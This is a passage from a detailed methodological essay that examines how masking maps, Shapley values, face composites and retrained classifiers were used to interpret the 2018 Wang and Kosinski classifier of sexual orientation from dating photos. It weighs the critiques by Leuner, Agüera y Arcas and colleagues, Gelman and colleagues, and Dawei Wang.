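| both eyes show the cue | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| the left eye shows the cue | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 |

*InstaSHAP* (2025) calls the first kind of interaction redundant and the second synergistic, and explains that in both cases the Shapley value splits the shared effect equally among the regions. Someone who sees only "0.4 and 0.4" can't tell whether one eye would have been enough. Comparing the single and joint drops is enough to distinguish the three rules.

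The third row, unlike the first, matches Wang and Kosinski's explanation of their lopsided maps. A classifier that can work from either eye would produce a symmetrical map, with both eyes blue. Mirroring all 100 photographs and repeating the test would help identify the cause of the asymmetry. If the more sensitive eye stays on the same side of the frame, the network treats the two sides differently. If it switches sides, the asymmetry comes from the photographs, perhaps from the side on which people part their hair.

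The Shapley value also depends on how a region's absence is defined, a choice that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based methods. Correlated eyes raise the same problem as the window and the lamp in the first section. Suppose half of all people have the cue, always in both eyes. For the classifier that reads only the left eye, filling a hidden eye with one from a random person gives a person with the cue Shapley values of 0.4 for the left eye and 0 for the right. Drawing the hidden eye from people who match the visible one instead gives each eye 0.2.

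Shapley values also have more general faults. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example with three quantities, where the second is the first plus some noise, the third is the second plus some noise, and the outcome depends directly on only the third. The first quantity adds no information about the outcome once the other two are known, but its Shapley value is still positive. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of features, four or more, some yes-or-no functions give a logically irrelevant feature a Shapley value as large as any other feature's. The proof constructs such functions but doesn't show how often trained image classifiers behave like them.

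The amount of computation is the more practical obstacle. Masking every pair of squares in one of Wang and Kosinski's photographs would take 523,776 copies, and an exact Shapley calculation would need 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations, a number with more than 300 digits. It is more sensible to use fewer, larger regions. Five regions, such as the two eyes, nose, mouth and hair, have only 32 combinations. Larger regions also deal with redundancy within a single eye. If an eye measures 42 by 21 pixels, it covers 18 of the small squares, so masking one leaves most of the eye visible.

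### A cue spread over the whole picture

Larger regions help when the evidence has a place. Some cues have none, and overall brightness is the simplest. Let m be the mean brightness of a photograph, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and suppose that a classifier computes

z = 10 × (m − 0.5).

This classifier uses only brightness. A photograph with brightness m = 0.5 has log-odds z = 0 and a score of 0.50. Brightening it by 0.1 raises z to 1 and the score to 0.73.

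The masking test on this classifier blacks out one square at a time, each covering 1/1,024 of the picture. Blacking out a mid-grey square, with a brightness of 0.5, lowers the mean brightness by 0.5/1,024, or about 0.0005, which lowers z by about 0.005. Near a score of 0.5, the score changes by a quarter of the change in z, so it falls by about 0.001. The change is the same for every mid-grey square, whether it is in the face or the background. Lowering the mean brightness by 0.1 would require blacking out about 205 of these squares, a fifth of the picture.

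If the classifier also responded to a local cue that changed the score by 0.05, that cue would have about 40 times the effect of any one square's brightness. The map would show a red spot on blue, and a reader would conclude that the classifier ignored everything outside the spot, even though brightening the whole photograph could change the score by 0.23. The absolute change of 0.01 caused by the mask's edges in the earlier example would be enough to hide the brightness effect.

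Blue on the 2018 maps therefore means that masking any one small square there didn't change the score much. The classifier could still depend on overall brightness, colour, sharpness or the tilt of the head. A simple test for brightness is to lighten the whole picture slightly, run the classifier again and compare the scores.

Kosinski and Wang describe the differences between the groups as "subtle and spread across many facial features". A test that masks a thousandth of the picture at a time is poorly suited to finding such differences.

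Leuner shows that dating photographs can contain a diffuse signal of this kind. He shrank each cropped face to 5 by 5 pixels, which leaves 75 colour values and no visible eyes, nose or mouth, and trained a new classifier on these blurred pictures. It reached an AUC of 63 per cent for men and 72 per cent for women. His version of the VGG-Face classifier reached 68 and 77 per cent on the sharp pictures.

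Leuner's result does not settle what Wang and Kosinski's classifier used, for two reasons. He retrained a classifier for the test, so the result concerns the information in the pictures he collected. Also, more than nine in ten of the photographs of gay people that he downloaded came from sites only for gay men or only for gay women, while all those of heterosexual people came from a general site. If the sites process pictures differently, some of the colour signal may come from that processing. Dawei Wang went further in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* and hid the face altogether.

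### What a face-recognition embedding keeps

Wang and Kosinski had good reason to expect that brightness and camera angle would matter little. VGG-Face had learned to give the same name to a person photographed in different places, in different light and with different expressions, which it would do badly if it encoded mainly the lighting. They trained only the last step on dating photographs, so the classifier was much less able to learn quirks of the website than a network trained from scratch. They add that it did about as well on a separate sample of Facebook pictures.

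But an embedding can recognise people without discarding everything else, as long as two photographs of one person lie closer together than photographs of two people. *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, an essay by the Google researchers Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell and the Princeton psychologist Todorov, reports experiments by Tom White on VGG-Face itself. A simple classifier using the model's output told happy from neutral faces 92 per cent of the time. Another picked out the faces turned to the right without error in 576 test images.

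Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*, ran a larger test on two other face-recognition networks. They took the embeddings of 24,502 images of 500 people, trained a linear classifier on 18,000 of them, and tried to recover facts about the remaining pictures:

| Recovered from the embedding | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
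| Turn of the head to the side | within 8.1 degrees | within 8.6 degrees |
| Head level, or tilted up or down | 77.0% correct | 71.5% correct |
| Photograph or video frame | 87.1% correct | 93.3% correct |

The result for sideways turn is impressive, since the angles ran from 0 to 90 degrees. The result for tilt is harder to judge, because most of the faces were roughly level and always answering "level" would also have scored above 50 per cent. Which numbers in the embedding changed with the view depended on the person, whereas Parde and colleagues had expected the same ones to change for everyone. Up to 55 per cent of the numbers differed between front and side views for one person, but only 2.5 per cent did for George W. Bush. A researcher therefore can't remove head pose from an embedding by deleting a few numbers.

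Training on identity may even preserve some of the cues that critics worry about. Parde and colleagues found that pictures of the singer Bono lay close together whichever way he faced, and suggest that his tinted sunglasses may be the reason. Glasses, a beard or a favourite camera angle help to identify a person if they recur across pictures, so training on identity does not push a network to discard them. Such training is therefore good evidence that a network ignores one-off accidents of a photograph, but much weaker evidence that it ignores a person's lasting habits.

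### Sensitive regions without direction or cause

A red nose on the map for men means that small changes at the nose altered this classifier's output, on average, for these 100 photographs. The map shows only the size of the changes in output, so it doesn't show whether masking the nose usually raised or lowered the score.

Covering part of a face can change a classifier's score in a surprising direction. *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (2016) tested two happiness classifiers by covering parts of one person's face with skin colour, to avoid hard edges. Covering the mouth lowered the happiness score considerably, but covering the eyes sometimes raised it. A map of absolute changes in the score would have marked the eyes as important in those cases without showing that they had been counting against happiness.

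Wang and Kosinski looked for the direction of the differences with composites and with a second classifier that used only the outlines and positions of facial features. Their masking test also can't show why the sensitive regions are associated with the label. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose that heterosexual men more often photograph themselves from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter. The nose and chin were among the sensitive regions for men, but they would be sensitive whether the men's jaws differed or the men only held their phones at different heights.

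Leuner tested the camera-angle explanation. He found no correlation between head pose and sexual orientation in his photographs, although he had first discarded all those with an upward or downward tilt of more than 10 degrees. He also ran his classifiers on pairs of the critics' self-portraits, in which the same person appeared with a different camera angle and different grooming or glasses. The predicted label did not change. These results count against camera angle as the main cue, at least for Leuner's classifiers, but a handful of portraits can't exclude a small effect across thousands of pictures.

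## Averaging the faces a classifier was most sure about

The masking maps showed where small changes affected the classifier's score, but not what kind of nose or jaw went with a high score. To find out, Wang and Kosinski averaged the photographs that the classifier had scored highest and lowest (Study 1c). Much of the later dispute is about how to interpret the four resulting faces.

### From extreme scores to four faces

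Wang and Kosinski worked through these steps separately for men and women:

1. They kept only photographs of people who faced the camera almost directly, within about two degrees.
2. They ranked these photographs by the classifier's score for "gay". They used 500 from each end of the ranking to find the average positions of facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the edge of the jaw, and 100 from each end to make the composites.
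3. They warped the photographs, stretching and squeezing each face until its landmarks fell on average positions.
4. They averaged the warped photographs pixel by pixel.

Warping goes further than the alignment in the first section. The composite takes its face shape from the average landmarks and its skin, hair and make-up from the average pixels.

Kosinski and Wang, in their author note, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in their critical essay, describe the following differences:

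| Feature | Men scored most likely gay, against least likely | Women scored most likely gay, against least likely |
|---|---|---|
| Jaw | narrower | larger |
| Nose | longer | shorter |
| Forehead | larger | smaller |
| Facial hair | less | |
| Skin | lighter | |
| Eye make-up | | less |
| Smile | | weaker |
| Shadow of a cap on the forehead | less | more |
| Glasses | visible | faintly visible |

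### The prenatal hormone reading

Wang and Kosinski concluded from these differences that the high-scoring men looked slightly more feminine than the low-scoring men, and the high-scoring women slightly more masculine than the low-scoring women. They connected this with the prenatal hormone theory of sexual orientation. According to the theory, a male fetus that gets too little androgen (male hormone), or a female fetus that gets too much, is more likely to grow up gay. Androgens also shape the face, so if the theory is right, gay people should tend to have gender-atypical faces.

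They interpreted facial hair and skin color in the same way, suggesting that a faint beard might come from low exposure to androgens before birth. To explain the darker skin of the low-scoring men, they cited research showing that testosterone stimulates the cells that make pigment.

Kosinski and Wang's claims for the theory vary in strength. The Conversation's *Gay-identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes than the origins of sexuality* quotes the paper as offering "strong support" for it. In the more cautious author note, they write that they did not design the study to explore the theory and that agreement with it doesn't prove it. They argue instead that the agreement supports the validity of their classifier. Using the faces to support the theory and the theory to validate the faces is circular unless there is independent evidence for one of them.

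According to the note itself, the theory predicts gender-atypical preferences as well as gender-atypical faces, so lighter make-up on high-scoring women would fit it about as well as a larger jaw. Even if the theory is true, its agreement with the composites can't show whether the classifier had detected facial structure or make-up.

### Galton's composites of criminals

Composites are much older than computers. *Composite Portraits*, a talk the scientist Francis Galton gave in 1878, describes how to make one with a camera. He hung eight portraits on the same two pins so that their eyes lined up. If a single portrait needed an eighty-second exposure, he exposed the same photographic plate to each of the eight for ten seconds.

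Galton pointed out that a wide, soft outline in a composite means the faces differed a lot there. The warping in Study 1c removes most of this clue because it moves every jaw to the same line before averaging. The composite therefore has a crisp jaw even if the 100 jaws varied widely.

Galton's first subjects were men convicted of murder, manslaughter or violent robbery. He had hoped to find criminal types, but the composites were better looking than the men in them, and the "villainous irregularities" had vanished. He still concluded that the composites represented the man who is liable to fall into crime. But averaging produces a plausible face from almost any set of similar portraits, whether or not the people share a type, and Galton had no composites of men who had committed no crime for comparison. Study 1c pairs each high-scoring composite with a low-scoring one, so the two can be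 compared.

### How a composite can display a cue the classifier ignores

The classifier's score decides which photographs enter a composite, but everything in those photographs goes into the average. Suppose a classifier uses only the brightness of a photograph and ignores the width of the smile. In this imaginary collection, people in brighter photographs tend to smile more, with a correlation of 0.6. Both cues follow bell curves and are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and the average smile widens in proportion to brightness.

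The researcher selects the top 1 per cent by score, which here means the brightest 1 per cent. These are the photographs with A above 2.33. For a bell curve, the average above a cut-off is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the share of cases beyond it:

average A = 0.0267 / 0.01 = 2.67

average B = 0.6 × 2.67 = 1.60

The bottom 1 per cent averages −2.67 for brightness and −1.60 for the smile. Widening the smile in any of these photographs without changing the brightness would not change the classifier's score. But because the two composites differ by 3.2 standard deviations in the smile, a reader will naturally, and wrongly, conclude that the classifier looks for smiles.

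Much weaker correlations also show up in the composites. If B has a correlation of only 0.1 with A, the composites still differ by 0.53 standard deviations in B. Chance alone would make two composites of 100 unrelated photographs each differ by about √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.14 standard deviations. The difference in B is nearly four times that, so it would probably recur if the study were repeated with new photographs from the same source.

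A researcher who suspects that brightness is the real cue can check by comparing photographs of equal brightness. Among these, the score no longer varies with the smile. But the researcher has to think of brightness first, and the composites may not suggest it if the smile is more noticeable.

Averaging can also hide a feature the classifier uses. If a classifier uses only nose length, and gives high scores to both unusually long and unusually short noses, the high-scoring composite will have an ordinary nose.

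### Mixed subgroups and exaggerated differences

Averaging also hides which features occur together. Suppose 50 of the 100 high-scoring men wear glasses and are clean-shaven, and the other 50 have beards but no glasses. The composite shows a man with faint glasses and a faint beard, although none of the men has both. If 50 men had both glasses and a beard and the other 50 had neither, the composite could look the same. To find out what kinds of men the classifier scored highly, a researcher would have to sort the photographs into clusters and average each cluster separately.

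Because Study 1c took photographs from the ends of the ranking, its composites also look more different than the groups are. The AUC for men with one photograph each was 0.81, as reported in the previous section. If scores follow a bell curve of the same width in each group, the group averages are about 1.24 standard deviations apart. In a sample with equal numbers of gay and heterosexual men, the averages of the top and bottom 1 per cent by score would be about 6.1 standard deviations apart, nearly five times as far. Visible cues that correlate with the score also spread apart, in proportion to the strength of the correlation.

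The composites are averages of the photographs with the most extreme scores, although Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe them as images of the gay and straight people in the sample. They point out that the gay man's composite wears glasses, which shows that glasses were common among the highest-scoring men, but not how common they were among gay men in general. The extreme photographs are, however, the better choice for finding out what went with the classifier's score.

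Kosinski and Wang make a similar slip in the author note. In the caption, they correctly describe the composites as averages of the faces "classified as most likely to be gay or straight", but in the text beside it they say what gay men's jaws and noses tend to be like. Showing that requires measurements from all the gay men in the sample, or a random selection of them.

Bovet, Tognetti and Pollet (2022), in *Methodological issues when using face prototypes*, describe a further statistical problem with composites, which they call prototypes. Psychologists often show a pair of composites to hundreds of volunteers to test whether a personality trait is visible in faces. Bovet and colleagues reviewed 21 published papers that used one such collection. Its maker had produced 188 composites from the faces of 81 people, with ten faces in each, and some composites for different traits shared seven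 faces. All 21 papers used a single composite per group. Adding volunteers makes the judgement of that composite more precise, but adds no evidence about faces outside it. Bovet and colleagues compare this to having 200 people measure the height of the same man and the same woman to find out whether men are taller.

Study 1c uses 100 photographs per composite, so chance affects its composites much less than it would with ten. Bovet and colleagues recommend making several composites per group, and the 500 highest-scoring photographs would be enough for five composites of 100. A narrow jaw that appeared in only two of the five would look like an accident of selection. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the jaw appeared in all five, but it could still be a cue like the smile in the worked example.

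### A classifier that sees only outlines

As further evidence for anatomy, Wang and Kosinski trained new classifiers in Study 3 on the positions of facial landmarks alone, without any skin, hair or make-up. With five photographs per person, the face contour (the outline of the lower face and jaw) gave an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women, compared with 0.91 and 0.83 for the full classifier.

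This test uses a retrained classifier, so it doesn't show whether the original one used the outlines. It does rule out some explanations for the retrained classifier's result, because a classifier that receives only the coordinates of a jawline can't respond directly to eyeshadow or skin colour.

In the author note, Kosinski and Wang cite the contour result as evidence against the claim that the method works only because gay men have better style or take better pictures. But the contour of a face in a photograph depends on more than bone. A smile changes the shape of the cheeks and mouth, and a lower camera makes the chin look larger. A beard can hide the jaw, and then the software must either estimate the jaw's position or follow the edge of the hair. Since the high-scoring men had less facial hair, some of the difference in "jaw width" could come from beards.

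### Seven questions in place of a photograph

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried to show that habits alone could explain both the composites and the accuracy. They surveyed 8,000 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They asked 77 yes-or-no questions about things like make-up, glasses and beards, as well as gender and sexual orientation.

Many of the answers matched the composites:

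- **Eye make-up.** Lesbians reported wearing eyeshadow much less often than heterosexual women.
- **Glasses.** Men and women attracted to their own sex wore glasses more often, and more often said that they liked how they looked in them. Among women under 40, those attracted only to men were more likely to wear contact lenses, although both groups reported eyesight problems at roughly the same rate.
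- **Facial hair.** Men attracted only to women were 35 per cent more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache. Among men under 31, the figure was 75 per cent.
- **Skin.** Men attracted only to women were slightly more likely to say that their face was tanned. They were also 29 per cent more likely to work outdoors, or 39 per cent among those under 31.

The results for glasses are the most persuasive, because the follow-up questions tested a rival explanation. If poor eyesight explained the difference among women, the groups should have reported different rates of eyesight problems. The evidence on beards is weaker. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that same-sex-attracted men in their forties were as likely to have facial hair as other men, and take this as a sign of fashion. This counts against a general inability to grow beards, but the survey recorded only whether men had facial hair,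 not how thickly it grew when they stopped shaving.

The essay next used the answers to make predictions. Its measure is the AUC for pairs of one lesbian and one heterosexual woman. One rule used only eyeshadow: if one of the two wears it, guess that she is the heterosexual woman, and otherwise toss a coin. This was right 63 per cent of the time. For a single yes-or-no question like this,

AUC = ½ + ½ (p − q),

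where p and q are the shares of the two groups that answer "yes". A result of 0.63 therefore means that the shares differed by about 26 percentage points.

Adding six questions raised the result to about 70 per cent. The new questions covered make-up in general, long hair, short hair, coloured lipstick, liking one's looks in glasses and working outdoors. A simple linear classifier combined the seven answers, trained on 70 per cent of the respondents and tested on the other 30 per cent. The result is an average over 500 random splits. The photograph classifier's result for women was 71 per cent, using one picture of each.

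Five of the 253 lesbians in the survey were over six feet tall, compared with 16 of the 3,333 heterosexual women, so very tall women were about four times as common among the lesbians. But guessing orientation from height was right only 51 per cent of the time, because nearly all women in both groups were under six feet. A composite of the tallest women could therefore make height look like an important sign of orientation, even though it is almost useless for predicting an individual woman's orientation.

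The survey shows that a few facts about presentation can predict women's orientation about as well as the classifier did from one photograph. This weakens the argument that the classifier's high accuracy shows it used facial anatomy. The survey doesn't establish that the classifier used those facts, because the respondents were not the people in the photographs, and some of the answers, such as whether a woman ever wears make-up, might not be visible in any one picture. The essay also gives no comparable figure for men, for whom the classifier was more accurate, or for the 83 per cent accuracy it reached with five photographs per woman.

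### Where the camera was

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attribute the shape of the composites to camera angle. They suggest that heterosexual men tend to photograph themselves from below (as the previous section mentioned), heterosexual women from slightly above, and gay men and lesbians from directly in front. A low camera also makes the forehead look smaller, so it would account for all three differences in shape between the men's composites. A high camera would have the opposite effect on how heterosexual women look.

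They also found signs of a difference in camera angle in the composites. A low camera exposes the nostrils, and the composite of heterosexual men has darker nostrils than the composite of gay men. The women's composites show the opposite. Eyebrows look flatter and then more arched as the camera drops, and the essay argues that these changes also fit a difference in camera angle.

Study 1c used only near-frontal photographs, which the essay does not mention. This restriction considerably weakens the explanation, at least for the composites. If the tip of a nose stands 2 centimetres in front of the rest of the face, tilting the view by an angle θ moves the tip up or down by about 2 sin θ centimetres. That is 3.5 millimetres at 10 degrees, enough to change the look of the face, but only 0.7 millimetres at 2 degrees.

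The filter depends on accurate estimates of head pose, however. Software infers the angle from the same flat picture, where a short nose can look much like one photographed from below. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make this point about algorithms in general. If the estimates were off by several degrees, in different directions for different groups, the filter could have missed some of the effect of camera angle. The nostrils are a reason to check, although differences in lighting or nose shape could also darken them. Camera distance could also matter, because a camera held close enlarges the nose relative to the ears, even from straight ahead.

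The filter also applies only to the photographs in the composites, so it does not show how much camera angle contributed to the scores in the rest of the collection. Leuner later addressed that question with tests of head pose.

### What people choose to show

People can control camera angle and make-up, and some may use them to signal who they are. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) base their criticism on this in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*. The fallacy they describe is treating a social signal as if it were a physical property, like the colour of litmus paper, that stays the same when a researcher takes it out of its setting. People on a dating site want suitable partners to notice them, so Gelman and colleagues suspect that many of the distinctive features in the profile pictures are active choices.

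They offer an alternative explanation for the lighter skin of the high-scoring men: gay men may be more likely to edit their profile pictures. They also question how well the sample represents other people. If gay men on one site have less facial hair, that may be true only of the site's users. They accept that the classification results are interesting, but say the data provide no evidence about the origins of sexual orientation.

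Kosinski and Wang reply in the author note that the dating photographs were not especially revealing. They cite similar results on Facebook pictures, and add that human judges did no better on the dating photographs than earlier judges had on standardised laboratory pictures. Neither answer fully meets the objection. People choose their Facebook pictures too, and according to Gelman and colleagues, the gay men in that sample had liked at least two pages such as "Gay and fabulous", so they were already open about their orientation on the site.

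The comparison with laboratory pictures depends on which earlier experiments one counts. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite studies in which judges did no better than chance when the researchers controlled pose, lighting, glasses and make-up. They also cite an experiment in which judges were right about 58 per cent of the time on pictures men had posted of themselves, but 52 per cent on pictures posted by friends. But Gelman and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Tabak and Zayas that excluded glasses, make-up and facial hair, cropped out hair and ears, and removed the colour. Its 24 student judges were still right 60 per cent of the time. Gelman and colleagues object that the faces still had expressions, and a smile can also be a signal.

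Kosinski and Wang's strongest reply is that even if the classifier detected only grooming and lifestyle, it could still expose people who want to keep their orientation private, because many such choices are unconscious and hard to change. They are right about privacy, since that warning needs only evidence that the prediction works on the photographs people actually post. But the classifier's accuracy can't establish their claim about facial anatomy, because it doesn't show what causes the differences.

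As a more general check, Gelman and colleagues propose training classifiers on other pairs of groups, such as the users of two heterosexual dating sites or the driver's licence photographs of two states. If a classifier could separate the users of two heterosexual sites with an AUC near 0.8, local habits or picture processing would be enough to produce results as strong as those for sexual orientation. An AUC near 0.5 would make that explanation less likely.

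### Which disagreements the composites can settle

The composites do settle some things. They refute the idea that the highest- and lowest-scoring photographs looked alike on average, and they give the direction of each difference, which the masking maps could not. They can't decide between explanations that predict the same average picture:

| Difference | Competing explanations | Evidence that would help to decide |
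|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin in high-scoring men | hormones, less sun, photo editing, lighting | unedited photographs in the same light, with skin that the sun rarely reaches |
| Less facial hair in high-scoring men | sparser growth, shaving | measurements of beard growth after a fixed time without shaving |
| Narrower jaw in high-scoring men | bone, beard, camera position | direct measurements of the face |
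| Weaker smile in high-scoring women | a cue the classifier uses, a companion of another cue | the same women photographed with and without a smile, and the change in score |
| Shadow on the forehead | caps, hair, overhead light | a look at the individual photographs |

Kosinski and Wang carried out the last of these checks by going through individual images by hand, and confirmed that the shadow on the foreheads of low-scoring men and high-scoring women came from baseball caps.

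## Hiding the whole face and training the classifier again

Small masks and composites leave the face in the picture, so neither shows how much a classifier could learn from the rest of the photograph. For his doctoral dissertation at Northwestern University, *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), Dawei Wang covered the faces in dating photographs with increasingly large masks and trained a new classifier for each mask size. (He is not the Wang of Wang and Kosinski.) The study also appeared in a psychology journal as *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*.

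### A second collection of dating photographs

Dawei Wang downloaded 412,446 photographs from 76,181 profiles on an American dating website and filtered them much as Wang and Kosinski had. He kept only photographs that showed a single, unobstructed face turned roughly to the camera, and only people whom software judged to be white and between 18 and 40. He then paired gay and heterosexual people of the same gender by age and number of photographs, which left 31,762 photographs. The dissertation's introduction gives the number of people as 15,286, but the tables add up to 15,464 (10,340 women and 5,124 men).

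The classifier followed the 2018 method, again with VGG-Face embeddings. Averaging the predictions over each person's photographs gave an AUC of 0.702 for women and 0.662 for men. With one photograph per person, the figures were 0.687 and 0.644. The result for women is close to the 2018 figure of 0.71, but the result for men is far below the 2018 figure of 0.81. Dawei Wang suggests that his smaller sample or the different website may explain the gap.

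He also trained a classifier on twelve numbers per person, which software had estimated from the photographs. They described facial expression, the angle of the head, glasses, and whether the eyes were open. This classifier scored 0.609 for women and 0.551 for men. He calls the women's result almost comparable to the full picture's. That is generous, but the twelve rough measurements did achieve about half of the full classifier's improvement over guessing.

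### From a full face to a two-pixel border

The 29 masks were rectangles in the centre of the picture, hiding from 3.3 to 96.7 per cent of its area. For each size, Dawei Wang masked every photograph, computed new embeddings with the unchanged VGG-Face, and trained and tested a new final step.

| Share of the picture hidden | AUC, women | AUC, men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.702 | 0.662 |
| 10% | 0.665 | 0.652 |
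| 50% | 0.620 | 0.602 |
| 80% | 0.575 | 0.580 |
| 96.7% | 0.540 | 0.568 |

All 29 classifiers did better than guessing for both genders. Even with the largest mask, the 95 per cent confidence intervals stayed above 0.5, at 0.529 to 0.551 for women and 0.552 to 0.583 for men. If that mask had the same proportions as the picture, it left a border about 2 pixels wide.

These effects are real but small. The dissertation converts each AUC into Cohen's d, the distance between two group averages in standard deviations, and calls the women's 0.620 a "huge" effect with a d of about 2.3. For bell-shaped scores of equal spread, the usual conversion is

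d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of cases below it. This gives a d of 0.43 for an AUC of 0.62, and only 0.14 for the women's border.

Dawei Wang takes the result as evidence that gay and heterosexual people choose different backgrounds, but hair, neck and collar can also show around the mask. A rectangle that hides half the picture leaves a margin of about 33 pixels on each side, and even a two-pixel border may cut through hair at the top and a neck at the bottom. Because software fits the crop to each face, the proportions of the face may affect how much neck or hair shows at the edge, so some anatomy could still affect the picture when the face is hidden.

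As a check, he covered the pictures completely, and the AUC fell to exactly 0.5. Any classifier would pass this test, because identical pictures get identical scores and every pair is a tie. A harder test would be to shuffle the labels among the people and repeat the whole procedure. This could reveal, for example, that photographs of the same person were used in both training and testing.

### Bright faces and bright walls

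The 2018 composites of high-scoring men had lighter skin, which Wang and Kosinski linked to hormones. To find out whether only the skin was lighter, Dawei Wang used a face-shaped mask to measure the brightness of the face and the background separately, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gay men's faces were brighter than heterosexual men's by 0.017, and their backgrounds by 0.018. Lesbians' faces were darker than heterosexual women's by 0.007, and their backgrounds by 0.011. He found no statistically reliable difference between the face and background gaps for either gender.

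Hormones before birth can't lighten the wall behind a person, so lighting, location or editing probably explains much of the lighter skin. The separate colours complicate this a little, however:

| Men's photographs | Heterosexual | Gay | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, red | 0.522 | 0.549 | 5.2% |
| Face, green | 0.398 | 0.414 | 4.0% |
| Face, blue | 0.359 | 0.368 | 2.5% |
| Background, red | 0.423 | 0.443 | 4.7% |
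| Background, green | 0.394 | 0.413 | 4.8% |
| Background, blue | 0.373 | 0.389 | 4.3% |

A longer exposure should raise all three colours by roughly the same proportion. The backgrounds fit that pattern, but in the faces red rose by twice the percentage that blue did. Dawei Wang concludes that the groups differ in brightness and not in hue, but his figures are also consistent with a small difference in the colour of the faces. Skin, make-up or a camera that adjusts skin tones could cause such a difference.

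He then tested how well brightness predicts the label by shrinking every photograph, enlarging it again to 224 pixels, and training a new final step:

| Width after shrinking | AUC, women | AUC, men |
|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 0.702 | 0.660 |
| 44 pixels | 0.702 | 0.668 |
| 16 pixels | 0.623 | 0.594 |
| 5 pixels | 0.575 | 0.578 |
| 1 pixel | 0.529 | 0.563 |

Shrinking the pictures to 44 pixels did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. At 16 pixels the features of the face were becoming unrecognisable, and at one pixel only the average red, green and blue remained. The classifier could still predict the label from those three numbers slightly better than chance.

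For men, the single colour did almost as well as the two-pixel border, with an AUC of 0.563 against 0.568. Since a border also shows how bright the background is, the border classifier may have learned little besides lighting. Giving every border the same average colour before retraining would test this. The AUC can't show whether the men chose bright photographs on purpose. Dawei Wang lists photo filters, flash, indoor and outdoor settings and skin tone as possible causes.

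### What Leuner ruled out, and what he didn't

Leuner's blurred pictures, also 5 pixels wide, gave much higher results from one photograph, 0.72 for women and 0.63 for men, compared with 0.565 and 0.564 in Dawei Wang's collection. Part of the gap may come from the method, because Leuner trained directly on the colour values and Dawei Wang passed the enlarged blur through VGG-Face. A more worrying explanation is that Leuner's photographs came from several websites, while Dawei Wang's came from only one. Leuner's 20,910 photographs also showed people from many countries and several ethnic groups. If the sites attracted different mixes of people, colour would predict the label for reasons unrelated to sexual orientation.

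Leuner tested some specific explanations, including head pose. In his summary, he reports no correlation between head pose and sexual orientation, but his detailed results show weak correlations. The largest were 0.16 for men's sideways head tilt and 0.10 for the up-and-down angle of women's faces. If the angles follow bell curves and the groups are equal in size, a correlation of 0.16 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.59, which is not negligible compared with the full classifier's 0.68. But the camera-angle argument concerns the up-and-down angle, which had a correlation of only 0.03 for men.

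Facial hair was another possible cue, since 57 per cent of the heterosexual men had some, against 44 per cent of the gay men. By the formula for a single yes-or-no question in the previous section, that difference alone gives an AUC of 0.565. Leuner selected 1,969 photographs with facial hair and 1,969 without from each group, and trained a new classifier on them. Its AUC was about 0.67, almost the same as before. A classifier can therefore perform about as well without using the presence of facial hair, although it could still use the length or style, because Leuner counted everything from short stubble to a full beard as facial hair.

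He did the same with men's glasses and again got about 0.67. The result could hardly have been different, because 20 per cent of the men in each group in his collection wore glasses, so glasses alone could not help tell the groups apart. Among women, 20 per cent of lesbians and 4 per cent of heterosexual women wore glasses, but too few heterosexual women did for a balanced sample.

The results for face shape are harder to reconcile with the 2018 study. Wang and Kosinski found that the facial contour predicted at least as well as any other part of the face, and used this as evidence for anatomy. In Leuner's landmark classifiers, the contour was among the weakest parts, the eyes were the strongest, and men's noses had no predictive value. A difference that arises before birth shouldn't depend much on which website the photos came from. But face shape varies more in a sample with several ethnic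 groups, which could hide a small difference in the jaw.

Leuner also made composites from his highest- and lowest-scoring photographs. They lacked the baseball cap shadow that was so noticeable in the 2018 composites, which suggests that the shadow had reflected the habits of one site's users. Leuner's composite of gay men showed more of a smile than his composite of heterosexual men, while Dawei Wang's software detected more smiling among heterosexual men. These two results are only loosely comparable, because one comes from extreme photographs and the other from whole groups. Brightness was more consistent, with gay men and heterosexual women having the lighter faces in both collections.

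### Why the heat maps can survive a faceless classifier

Dawei Wang's border result is compatible with Wang and Kosinski's claim that their classifier ignored the background, although the two seem to conflict. The 2018 maps came from testing a fixed model, while the border result came from a retrained one. A classifier trained only on the border has to use it, even though one trained on the whole face may give it no weight.

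In the dissertation, Dawei Wang concludes without enough evidence that the background influenced the classifier trained on full photographs. Wang could have tested this by leaving that classifier unchanged, swapping the borders of gay and heterosexual people's photographs, and measuring how much the scores changed.

His results weaken the argument that VGG-Face discards lighting and setting because it was built to recognise people. When the face was hidden, the network's embedding still held enough information about the border to predict the label. But when a face is present, the network's response to it may outweigh its response to the border.

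Dawei Wang's test is a form of remove and retrain, the technique from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The paper's results show how much retraining can change the outcome. A network trained on complete ImageNet photographs classified 76.68 per cent of new ones correctly. When the experimenters replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, the same network's accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on pictures altered in this way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held most of the information needed to classify the pictures, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

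The experimenters regard retraining as necessary because a fixed network may fail only because the pictures look strange. They illustrate this with artificial data of 16 numbers per case:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, with the label "yes" if z > 0.

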